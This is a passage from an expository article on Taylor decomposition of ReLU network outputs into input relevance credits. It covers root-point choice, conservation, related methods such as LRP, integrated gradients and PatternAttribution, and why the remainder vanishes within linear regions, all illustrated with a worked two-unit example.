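# Taylor decomposition of ReLU network outputs into input credits, and when the remainder vanishes

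## What it means to divide a network's output among its inputs

Taylor decomposition explains a single output of a neural network by writing it as a sum of amounts, one for each input, called relevance credits, or credits for short. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its credit produces a heatmap over the picture. The method is named after the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line or a flat plane. The credits add up to the output only if that approximation has no error. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design, the error can be exactly zero, because such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at kinks.

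*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a practical reason to divide a network's output among its inputs. When a network predicts a medical condition from a scan, a doctor who knows which part of the image led to the prediction can learn the model's weaknesses and allow for them.

### The parts of a ReLU network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. If the sum z is positive, a ReLU unit is active and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. This output is written max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, the logit, which a further formula converts into a probability. A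 decomposition deals with one output number at a time, written f(x), where x is the list of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand, and it will carry the examples from here on:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

f = h₁ + h₂

The unit h₁ has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, and h₂ has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −2. The output f is the sum of the two units. For the input x = (2, 1), the sum inside h₁ is 2·2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so h₁ = 3. The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 2·1 − 2 = 2, so h₂ = 2. The output is therefore f = 5, and the problem is to divide this 5 between x₁ and x₂. The table gives the same calculation for three other inputs, in which one or both values are zero.

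| x₁ | x₂ | Sum inside h₁ | h₁ | Sum inside h₂ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

### Linear models, and the property of conservation

The output of a linear model without a bias is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, which already has one term per input, so the credit of input i is Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. The sum inside h₁ is a model of this kind. At (2, 1) its terms are 4 and −1, which total 3, so x₂ lowered the sum by 1. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, likewise treat a positive credit as evidence that whatever the classifier detects is present, and a negative credit as evidence against it.

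The sum inside h₂ at (2, 1) has a term of 2 from each input and a bias of −2 that belongs to neither. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues split the bias equally, giving b/V to each of V inputs. Doing the same here leaves each input with a credit of 1. The equal split is a convention, and the model gives no reason to prefer it to an unequal one.

In both divisions, the credits sum to the output, a property called conservation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call a heatmap "conservative" when this holds for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues define a slightly more general property, completeness, in which the credits sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at some reference input. They call completeness a sanity check and consider it desirable when the score's numeric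 value matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

Conservation is a weak requirement, though. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over all the pixels satisfies the definition, and so does assigning all of it to the first pixel. In the running example, credits of 2.5 and 2.5 conserve the output, and so do credits of 5 and 0. Bach and colleagues give a subtler bad example, a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the sum inside h₁, it gives x₁ a credit of 2.4 and x₂ a credit of 0.6. The total is right, but x₂ gets positive credit even though it lowered the sum. A sensible division has to come from the function itself, and for a linear model the terms wᵢxᵢ provide one.

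A nonlinear model has no such terms to read off. In a linear model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, but in the running network the effect depends on the other input. In the table, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output when x₂ is 0, but 5 when x₂ is 1. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds nothing when x₁ is 0, but 1 when x₁ is 2. Crediting each input with what it adds on its own therefore gives a total of 4, while crediting each with what the output loses when that input alone drops to zero gives 6. The actual output is 5. The totals differ from the output because neither input alone lifts h₂ above zero, although together they bring it to 2, and because x₂ can lower h₁ only when x₁ has made it positive.

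### "What makes this a car?"

The gradient is an obvious substitute for the weights of a linear model. It lists the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) both hidden units are active, so the slope with respect to x₁ is 2 + 1 = 3 and the slope with respect to x₂ is −1 + 2 = 1. Adding 0.1 to x₁ would raise the output from 5 to 5.3.

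*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains why these slopes are not enough to divide the output among the inputs. A common form of sensitivity analysis scores each input by its squared derivative, which gives 9 and 1 for the running network. These scores sum to 10, the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up a local rate of change rather than the output of 5. For a network that detects cars, according to the paper, such scores address the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", when the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Suppose a bush hides one of the car's wheels. Changing the bush's pixels to show the wheel might raise the network's output a good deal, so those pixels could have large derivatives even though they contribute nothing to the current output.

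A function's output can be sensitive to one input while its value comes from the term containing another. A geoscience paper, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), uses the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0). The derivative is cos(0) = 1 with respect to X₁ and −sin(0) = 0 with respect to X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But its value is sin(0) + cos(0) = 0 + 1, all of which comes from the term containing X₂.

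ReLU networks can behave the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so multiplying it by the input value, as one multiplies weight by value in a linear model, gives the only input no credit for an output of 1.

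In both examples, the credit that seems right depends on a comparison. The cosine term contributes 1 relative to a state where it is 0, such as X₂ = π/2, and the ReLU network's input contributes 1 relative to x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to how people assign blame, which is by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image networks, they suggest using a black image to represent absence. Bach and colleagues instead choose the comparison input by its output. In their classifier, f(x) > 0 indicates that an object is present and f(x) < 0 that it is absent, so f(x) = 0 corresponds to maximal uncertainty. They aim to explain the prediction relative to an input where f is zero, called a root point. The gradient at x is a poor guide to this comparison because it need not point towards any nearby root.

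### The first-order Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion connects the slope of a function at one point with its value at another. For a function of one variable and a starting point a,

f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + remainder.

The first term of the Taylor expansion is the function's value at the starting point a. The second is the slope at a times (x − a). Together they give a straight-line estimate of f(x), and the remainder is the true value minus that estimate. For f(x) = x² and a = 1, the slope is 2. At x = 1.1 the estimate is 1.2 and the true value is 1.21, so the remainder is 0.01. At x = 3 the estimate is 5 and the true value is 9, so the remainder grows to 4.

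With several variables there is one slope and one distance for each. Let x̃ be a root point, so that f(x̃) = 0 and the opening term disappears. What is left is

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + remainder,

with every derivative evaluated at x̃. Each term of the sum concerns a single input, and Taylor decomposition takes that term as the input's credit Rᵢ. For a linear model without a bias, the all-zero input is a root. The derivative is then wᵢ, the distance is xᵢ, and the credit comes out as wᵢxᵢ, the same as before.

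The remainder is harder to assign. Take f = x₁x₂ − 1, which has a root at (1, 1), where both slopes are 1. At (4, 2) the output is 7. The credits are 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which leaves a remainder of 3, equal to (4 − 1)(2 − 1). Since this product depends on both inputs, there is no obvious single input to credit with it. Montavon and colleagues, in the 2015 preprint, make the same point about images: most higher-order terms involve several pixels and are difficult to redistribute, so they keep only the first-order terms. Conservation then fails by exactly the size of the remainder. A smooth function like this one has a remainder because it curves, whereas in a ReLU network the remainder comes from the kinks where units switch on or off between the root and the input.

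### From wage gaps to pixels

Economists were using the same arithmetic decades before anyone applied it to pixels. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, wanted to know how much of the gap between men's and women's average wages reflected differences in their characteristics, such as schooling, and how much reflected discrimination. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, set the method out. An analyst fits one linear wage equation for men, with coefficients β_M, and another for women, with coefficients β_F. If x̄_M and x̄_F are the two groups' average characteristics, then

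wage gap = x̄_F · (β_M − β_F) + β_M · (x̄_M − x̄_F).

The part containing β_M − β_F compares what a woman with average characteristics would earn under the men's equation with what she earns under the women's. Oaxaca attributed this part to discrimination. The remaining part splits up by characteristic. If men averaged two more years of experience than women, and each year added 3 per cent to wages in the men's equation, experience would account for about 6 points of the gap. Like a Taylor credit, this amount is a slope times a distance from a reference.

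Alan Blinder published a very similar decomposition in the same year. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 decomposition is a special case, covering yes-or-no outcomes and characteristics that fall into categories. The sizes of the parts in the wage decomposition depend on which group the analyst uses as the reference, a weakness that also arises with networks. Bazen and colleagues conclude that there is in general no unique measure of the extent of discrimination.

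In *The Taylor Decomposition*, Bazen and Joutard (2013) showed that Oaxaca's formula can be derived as a first-order Taylor expansion. They then expanded nonlinear models in the same way, including the probit model of yes-or-no choices and the Weibull model of durations. These expansions leave a remainder, which they argue "will always be present in nonlinear models" unless the analyst chooses an ad hoc or tautological basis. A ReLU network need not have a remainder on every input, because it is nonlinear as a whole but exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each of its pieces.

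In their 2016 paper with Magdalou, the two economists removed the remainder differently, by replacing the slope at a single point with its average along the straight line between the two groups' means. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for networks a year later, uses the same formula, with a reference input and the actual input in place of the two means. Sundararajan and colleagues relate it to the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, from another branch of economics, for sharing the cost of a project among its participants.

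Bach and colleagues brought the problem to image classifiers in July 2015 and offered two solutions. One was a Taylor expansion of the whole classifier around a root close to the image. The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, preserving the total at each layer. LRP needs no second input for comparison, but preserving the total doesn't determine how each neuron should divide its credit among the neurons that feed it.

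Montavon and colleagues posted their preprint that December and published a journal version in 2017. They named Bazen and Joutard's generalisation of Oaxaca as a theoretical foundation for assigning credit, and judged that the choice of propagation rules in LRP had so far been mainly heuristic. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, joins the two approaches. It uses a separate small expansion for each neuron instead of one large expansion, and derives the propagation rules from the root chosen for each neuron.

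## Expanding the whole network around a root point

The simplest Taylor decomposition treats a network as one function f and ignores its layers. With a root x̃, input i receives the credit

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

An expansion around a point a that is not a root also contains the constant term f(a), which is not assigned to any input. If f(a) were 2, the credits would sum to 2 less than the output even with no remainder. At a root, f(a) is zero, so the credits sum to the output whenever the remainder is zero.

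The root also determines how the inputs share the network's biases. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), a paper on networks that combine several sensors, rearranges the expansion into a slope times each input plus a constant. The two design choices it names are the root at which to take the slopes and the way to redistribute the constant. When both units of the running network are active, f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the −2 belongs to neither input. The point (0.4, 0.8) is a root, because the sums inside h₁ and h₂ are both zero there. With the slopes 3 and 1, the credits at (2, 1) are 3 · (2 − 0.4) = 4.8 and 1 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, which sum to 5. Slope times input alone would give 6 and 1, so using this root lowers the credit for x₁ by 1.2 and the credit for x₂ by 0.8, which together account for the −2.

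### Three criteria for a heatmap

Montavon and colleagues consider a function f that is never negative, where zero means the object is absent and a larger value means it is more likely to be present or present in a larger amount. They call a heatmap positive if no credit is below zero, and consistent if it is both positive and conservative. A consistent heatmap must be blank when f(x) = 0, because non-negative credits that sum to zero are all zero. Conservation alone would allow credits that cancel, such as 3 and −3.

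The two trivial heatmaps from the previous section, the even spread and the one with all the credit on the first pixel, are both consistent, although neither depends on where things appear in the picture. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list in advance every property that makes a heatmap meaningful. The choice of algorithm has to supply the missing properties implicitly, and the definitions are for checking the result.

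Positivity is a strong assumption because it means that no pixel can count as evidence against the object. The linear credits of 4 and −1 for the sum 2x₁ − x₂ violate it, although they describe that sum exactly. Whether a credit is negative also depends on the root point.

### The root as a free choice

Bach and colleagues call the starting point of the expansion a free parameter. There are many possible choices even for a linear function, whose expansion never has a remainder. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ equals 3 at (2, 1) and has a whole line of roots. The table gives the credits for four of these roots.

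| Root | Change in x₁ from the root | Change in x₂ from the root | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.8, 1.6) | 1.2 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The rule based on absolute sizes in the previous section also produced the credits 2.4 and 0.6. The positive credit for x₂ is correct relative to the root (0.8, 1.6), because x₂ is lower at the input than at the root, and lowering x₂ raises the sum. It is wrong relative to zero, as it seemed to be in the previous section.

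The 3 can be divided in any other way too. The root (2 − R₁/2, 1 + R₂) gives credits R₁ and R₂ for any pair that sums to 3. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) likewise objects that the theory behind the neuron-by-neuron method restricts the root too little, so that "any explanation could be justified".

Choosing a good root therefore requires a criterion other than conservation. Montavon and colleagues imagine a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph of a building, their root is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The two images differ only at the building, so multiplying their difference by the slopes gives a heatmap with no credit on the surroundings. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so they add up its three credits.

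### The nearest root

A root that removes the object and changes little else should lie close to x. Bach and colleagues have a further reason to want a close root, which is that the remainder tends to shrink with distance. The nearest root solves the problem

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² over ξ, subject to f(ξ) = 0 and ξ ∈ 𝒳,

where 𝒳 is the set of permitted inputs, such as images with pixel values in the allowed range.

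For a smooth function, Montavon and colleagues state that the nearest root gives no negative credits. Suppose that the gradient at the nearest root x̃ is not zero and that x̃ is not at the edge of 𝒳. The roots around x̃ then form a smooth surface. If the line from x̃ to x met this surface at a slant, sliding x̃ a little along the surface would bring it closer to x, so x̃ would not be the nearest root. The line must be perpendicular to the surface. The gradient is perpendicular to it as well, so x − x̃ = λ∇f(x̃) for some number λ, and the credits become

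Rᵢ = λ · (∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃))².

When f(x) is positive, λ is also positive. Because x̃ is the root nearest to x, no other root lies between them, so f must rise from zero as one moves from x̃ towards x. Each credit is therefore a positive number times a square.

The argument does not bound the remainder, so these credits are positive but not conservative. A second problem is that the three criteria assume a function that is never negative. Such a function is at its minimum at a root, so if it is smooth, its gradient there is zero and every credit vanishes. Montavon and colleagues avoid this by replacing each ReLU with the smooth function (1/t) · log(0.5 + 0.5e^{tz}), which is slightly negative for negative z and approaches max(0, z) as t grows.

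The running example network is zero wherever 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2. These conditions define a wedge whose tip, (0.4, 0.8), is its nearest point to (2, 1), at a distance of about 1.61. The function has a kink at the tip, where four linear pieces with different gradients meet, so the credits depend on which gradient one uses.

| Units active on the piece | Gradient | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Sum |
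|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | (3, 1) | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| h₁ only | (2, −1) | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| h₂ only | (1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient from the side where both units are active recovers the output, because both stay active from the tip to (2, 1). The gradient from the side where only h₁ is active gives x₂ a negative credit at the nearest root, which could not happen with a smooth function. Common deep-learning software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it would return no credit. If the two ReLUs are smoothed, the credits at the nearest root of the smoothed network approach 2.51 and 0.04 as t grows. These are non-negative but add up to little more than half of the output.

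### Sensitivity analysis as a very short expansion

Sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by its squared derivative, turns out to be a Taylor decomposition with a badly placed reference. Montavon and colleagues expand f around a point a tiny step downhill from x, namely ξ = x − δ∇f(x) with δ small. The gradient is the same at both points if f is linear over so short a distance. The difference x − ξ is δ∇f(x), so the expansion reads

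f(x) = f(ξ) + Σᵢ δ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

The terms of the sum are the sensitivity scores multiplied by δ. They are never negative and there is no remainder, but ξ is not a root, so nearly all of the output remains in f(ξ). In the running example network with δ = 0.01, the reference is (1.97, 0.99) and the output there is 4.90. The credits are 0.09 and 0.01, which leaves 98 per cent of the output unassigned, and only the ratio between the scores is informative.

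A longer step in the same direction does reach a root, though a poor one. From (2, 1), the direction of steepest descent is −(3, 1). Moving in a straight line that way switches off h₂ first and reaches zero output at (0.2, 0.4), about 1.90 from the input and further than the tip of the wedge. Only h₁ is active on the input side of this root, so the credits are 3.6 and −0.6, leaving out the 2 that h₂ contributes.

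### Searching for roots in deep networks

With two inputs, a drawing is enough to find the nearest root. For an image classifier, finding it requires an iterative search that repeatedly evaluates the network and its gradient. Montavon and colleagues add that the problem may be non-convex, so the search can end at a root that is nearest only among its neighbours, or fail to find one. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they instead used the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value.

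Bach and colleagues suggest a search that takes less computation and uses other data points. Take an input x′ whose output has the opposite sign to that of x. Because the function is continuous, it must cross zero somewhere on the line between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates a crossing. Each x′ yields one root, and one can keep the root with the smallest remainder or average over several good ones. This works for a classifier with positive and negative scores, but not for the network in the running example, whose output never goes below zero.

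Even a perfect search may not find a suitable root point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, points out that some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to nearly all, so a prediction mixes local and global effects. This mix may make it difficult or impossible to find a root point where a single linear expansion captures the prediction.

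The nearest root can also be an adversarial example, an input with changes too small to see that alter the output drastically. This can happen because the nearest root is defined by the smallest change that brings the output to zero. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and the output has a slope of 0.02 with respect to each. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the output would then reduce it by about 10. The object would still be plainly visible in such a root, and the difference x − x̃ would be a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Credits computed from that difference describe a weakness of the network more than the object in the image.

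The formula also takes the slopes at the root and applies them over the whole distance to x, although they may change along the way. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly slopes change in ReLU networks with random starting weights. Their test networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and they computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

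They explain this by counting paths. The slope is a sum over the paths through the network on which every unit is active. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both of two given inputs. Each layer then halves the share of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second. The correlation between the two slopes therefore falls as 1/2ᴸ with the number of layers L, and is below 0.001 at ten layers. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with suitable rescaling.

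This theory covers networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but some remains after training. The 2020 review includes a test of VGG-16, an image classifier, on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changes much faster from frame to frame than the output does. Two roots that look alike to a person could therefore produce quite different heatmaps.

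A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as effectively replacing f with a smoothed version, so the averaged gradient belongs to a different function from the one that made the decision. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) questions the term "noise" and links the gradient's rapid variation to how sharply the network's function changes. On that view, smoothing makes a heatmap easier to read by leaving out part of what the network does.

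### Learning the root from data

The data might help identify a sensible root when the network alone cannot. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, start from a linear model with two inputs, y + ε and ε, where y is the quantity to predict and ε is a disturbance. The model recovers y by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. They call the part of the input that varies with y the signal, here (y, 0), and the rest the distractor, here (ε, ε).

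If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. An all-zero root gives credits of 2.5 and −2, two large numbers that mostly cancel. The nearest root, (2.25, 2.25), gives 0.25 to each input. Using the distractor (2, 2) as the root gives the full 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second. Kindermans and colleagues consider this last division correct, since only the first input contains any information about y. The weights alone do not determine this division, because infinitely many roots satisfy the same equation.

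Their method, PatternAttribution, estimates the distractor from training data and applies the idea to each neuron separately, as deep Taylor decomposition does. For a linear neuron with weights w and output y = w·x, it computes the pattern

a = cov(x, y) / var(y),

which measures how each input varies together with the output. The root is x̃ = x − a·y, and input i receives the credit wᵢaᵢy. For a ReLU, the method estimates the pattern from the cases in which the neuron is active. The proportions wᵢaᵢ are then the same for every image that activates the neuron.

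They tested this on VGG-16 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The first test measured how well a linear model could predict a neuron's output from the supposed distractor, which should ideally contain no information about that output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction did hardly better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the correlation. In the second test, they covered 9 × 9 pixel patches of the image in order of credit and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The pattern designed for ReLUs produced the steepest fall by a large margin. The simpler linear pattern did worse than an all-zero root, though it had done well in many layers on the first test.

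The two-input example also raises an objection to the method. The model uses its second input, and setting that input to zero would change the output from 0.5 to 2.5. A credit of zero is right if credits should show which inputs contain information about y, but the −2 from the all-zero root is more informative if they should show which inputs the model used.

*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) treats the choice of root as an optimisation problem. It responds to the finding that roots can lie outside the region where the function is linear, which undermines deep Taylor decomposition. It uses gradient descent to learn a general procedure for inferring roots, selects the final root under constraints, and reports clearly better explanations for a range of classifiers.

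Integrated gradients also requires a reference, and research on choosing one has taken a similar direction. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) select a separate reference for each input from the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally, to give the sign of each credit an unambiguous meaning. They have tested the idea on synthetic data. Other researchers average over many references, often drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) instead specifies the reference by the network's predicted probabilities, much as a root is defined by the network's output.

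### Shifting the inputs

A reference can also assign credit to something that has no influence on the output. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with pairs of networks that differ only in how they encode their inputs. The first network read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The networks had identical weights, and the second network's first-layer biases cancelled the shift, so both gave the same output and gradient for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should produce the same heatmap for both.

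We can do the same to the running example network by adding 1 to both inputs and changing the biases of h₁ and h₂ from 0 and −2 to −1 and −5. The input (2, 1) becomes (3, 2), but the sums inside the units are still 3 and 2, and the output is still 5. Gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the input's value, nevertheless changes from 6 and 1 to 9 and 2.

Two further versions of the experiment used an image of a checkered box and a hand-drawn cat as the shift. To build the cat, Kindermans and colleagues chose the heatmap they wanted, divided it by the gradient and subtracted the original digit. They then limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so the digit remained visible. The table shows whether each method's heatmap stayed the same.

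| Method and reference | Uniform shift | Checkered box | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero image | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, darkest pixel value everywhere | same | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, all-zero root (equivalent to LRP) | changed | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution root | same | same | same |

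The methods that failed the last test showed a cat in their explanation of a digit. A uniform image set to the darkest pixel value changes with a uniform shift, so it passes the first test, but it cannot follow a checkered pattern. PatternAttribution passes because adding a constant to the data doesn't change the covariances. SmoothGrad made no difference because it inherits the behaviour of the method it smooths.

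The all-zero image arguably should not remain the reference once a shift in the data has changed what zero means. Shifting the reference together with the data would restore the original heatmap, and the paper notes that normalising the data first would fix many of the methods. But this requires knowing about the shift. In audio or text, a poor reference could easily go unnoticed because there would be no visible sign like the stray cat.

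Any such shift moves every root by the same amount as the input, so the distance from the input to each root stays the same. The nearest root therefore moves with the input automatically, as long as the permitted range of inputs shifts too. In the shifted example network, the tip of the wedge is at (1.4, 1.8), and the credits computed with the gradient from the active side are still 4.8 and 0.2.

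## When the remainder is zero: linear regions and the kinks between them

Expanding the example network around the root (0.4, 0.8) recovers the whole output of 5 at (2, 1), provided the slopes come from the side where both units are active. No ReLU switches on or off along the straight line from this root to the input. Expanding around the origin, which is also a root, recovers at most 3 because one ReLU switches along the line to the input.

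### Regions of constant slope

A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU units are active. The network in the running example has two units and four regions.

| Active units | Inputs in the region | Output there |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 2x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ > 2 | 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| h₁ only | 2x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 | 2x₁ − x₂ |
| h₂ only | 2x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ > 2 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
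| neither | 2x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 | 0 |

In each region, the output of a ReLU network of any depth is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Once we know which units are active, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the layers combine into a single expression g · x + c, where g is the list of slopes and g · x is g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + ….

Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per unit. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) derives this description layer by layer. The sum inside a first-layer unit is affine in the inputs, so requiring it to be positive confines the input to one side of a line, or of a hyperplane when there are more inputs. Within those limits, the first layer's outputs are also affine, which makes the sums inside the second layer affine,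 and the same reasoning applies up to the last layer.

A set of this kind is convex, meaning the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves this and shows that the boundary of a unit in a later layer can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If the example network had a further unit max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 3), that unit's boundary would follow the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 5 where both hidden units are active and the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 where only h₁ is. It would bend where the two lines meet, which is on the boundary of h₂.

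Many authors call these sets activation regions and keep "linear region" for a connected set on which the slopes are constant. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024), activation regions and linear regions coincide for all but exceptional weights, under a mild assumption. Hanin and Rolnick mention one way they can differ. When a whole layer is inactive, earlier units switch on and off without affecting the output, so several activation regions merge into one larger region, which need not be convex.

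### The condition for an exact expansion

Suppose that the input x and the root x̃ lie in the same region, where f(x) = g · x + c. Subtracting the value at the root from the value at the input removes the constant:

f(x) − f(x̃) = g · (x − x̃).

Since f(x̃) = 0, the left side is the output. The right side is the sum of the Taylor credits, so the remainder is zero. The network is continuous, so the same affine expression also holds on the edges of the region. The root therefore only has to lie in the region or on its edges.

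The root (0.4, 0.8) is on such an edge, at the corner where all four regions meet, so the gradient has to come from the region containing (2, 1). The simplest way to get it is to compute the gradient at the input instead of the root. If both points lie in the closure of the same region and the input isn't on an edge, the gradient at the input is the g in the equation.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, by Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf, states the condition as a requirement of Taylor's theorem, which assumes that the derivatives are continuous around the input and the root. They add that the error has no bound if the root is in a different linear region from the input, because the gradient there may differ substantially.

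The remainder can be nonzero even when the gradient is the same at both points. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, stays flat until 2, and then rises with slope 1 again. At x = 3 its output is 2. The slope just to the right of the root x̃ = 0 is also 1, so the credit is 1 · (3 − 0) = 3, which is 1 more than the output. The two rising stretches have different constant terms, since the function is x on the first and x − 1 on the second.

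### "Higher-order terms are zero"

Explanations of the method often leave out the remainder on the grounds that the higher-order terms of a ReLU network are zero. This is misleading unless the root is in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf make the claim and then add this condition. Montavon and colleagues also include it in their 2017 tutorial, where they make the claim for ReLU networks without biases.

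All second and higher derivatives of a ReLU network are zero at every point that is not on a kink, so higher-order terms add nothing to an expansion around such a point. But the remainder can still be large. The expansion from the origin, for example, leaves out 2 of the 5.

For a smooth function, the link between the second derivative and the remainder is an integral along the line from the root to the input. Let φ(t) be the function's value a fraction t of the way along. Then

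remainder = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt.

For x² expanded around 1 and evaluated at 3, φ(t) = (1 + 2t)² and φ″(t) = 8, which gives a remainder of 4, as in the first section. For a ReLU network, φ″ is zero between kinks and does not exist at them, because the slope jumps there. The whole remainder comes from those jumps, so a sum over them replaces the integral.

### The remainder as a sum over kinks

Imagine moving from the root to the input in a straight line. Let g₀ be the gradient just after leaving the root, and suppose the line crosses kinks at fractions t₁, t₂ and so on of the way. At kink k the gradient changes by Δgₖ. With no kinks, the output would rise by g₀ · (x − x̃) in total, which is the sum of the credits. The jump at kink k changes the rate of increase by Δgₖ · (x − x̃), and this change lasts for the remaining fraction 1 − tₖ of the journey. Adding up the changes gives

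f(x) = g₀ · (x − x̃) + Σₖ (1 − tₖ) Δgₖ · (x − x̃),

and the sum over k is the remainder.

In the running network, take the origin as the root and (2, 1) as the input. The sum inside h₁ is 0 at the origin and becomes positive with the smallest step towards the input. The sum inside h₂ is still close to −2 at that point, so the gradient just off the origin is (2, −1) and the credits are 4 and −1. The points on the line are (2t, t), where the sum inside h₂ is 4t − 2. It reaches zero at t = 0.5, and the gradient jumps there from (2, −1) to (3, 1), so Δg = (1, 2). The remainder is

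(1 − 0.5) · (1·2 + 2·1) = 2,

which together with the credits' total of 3 makes up the output of 5.

Gradient × input uses the gradient at the input instead. That gradient already includes every jump, so multiplying it by the full distance counts each jump as if it had happened at the root. The jump at kink k then counts for a stretch tₖ in which it had not yet occurred, and the remainder becomes

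−Σₖ tₖ Δgₖ · (x − x̃).

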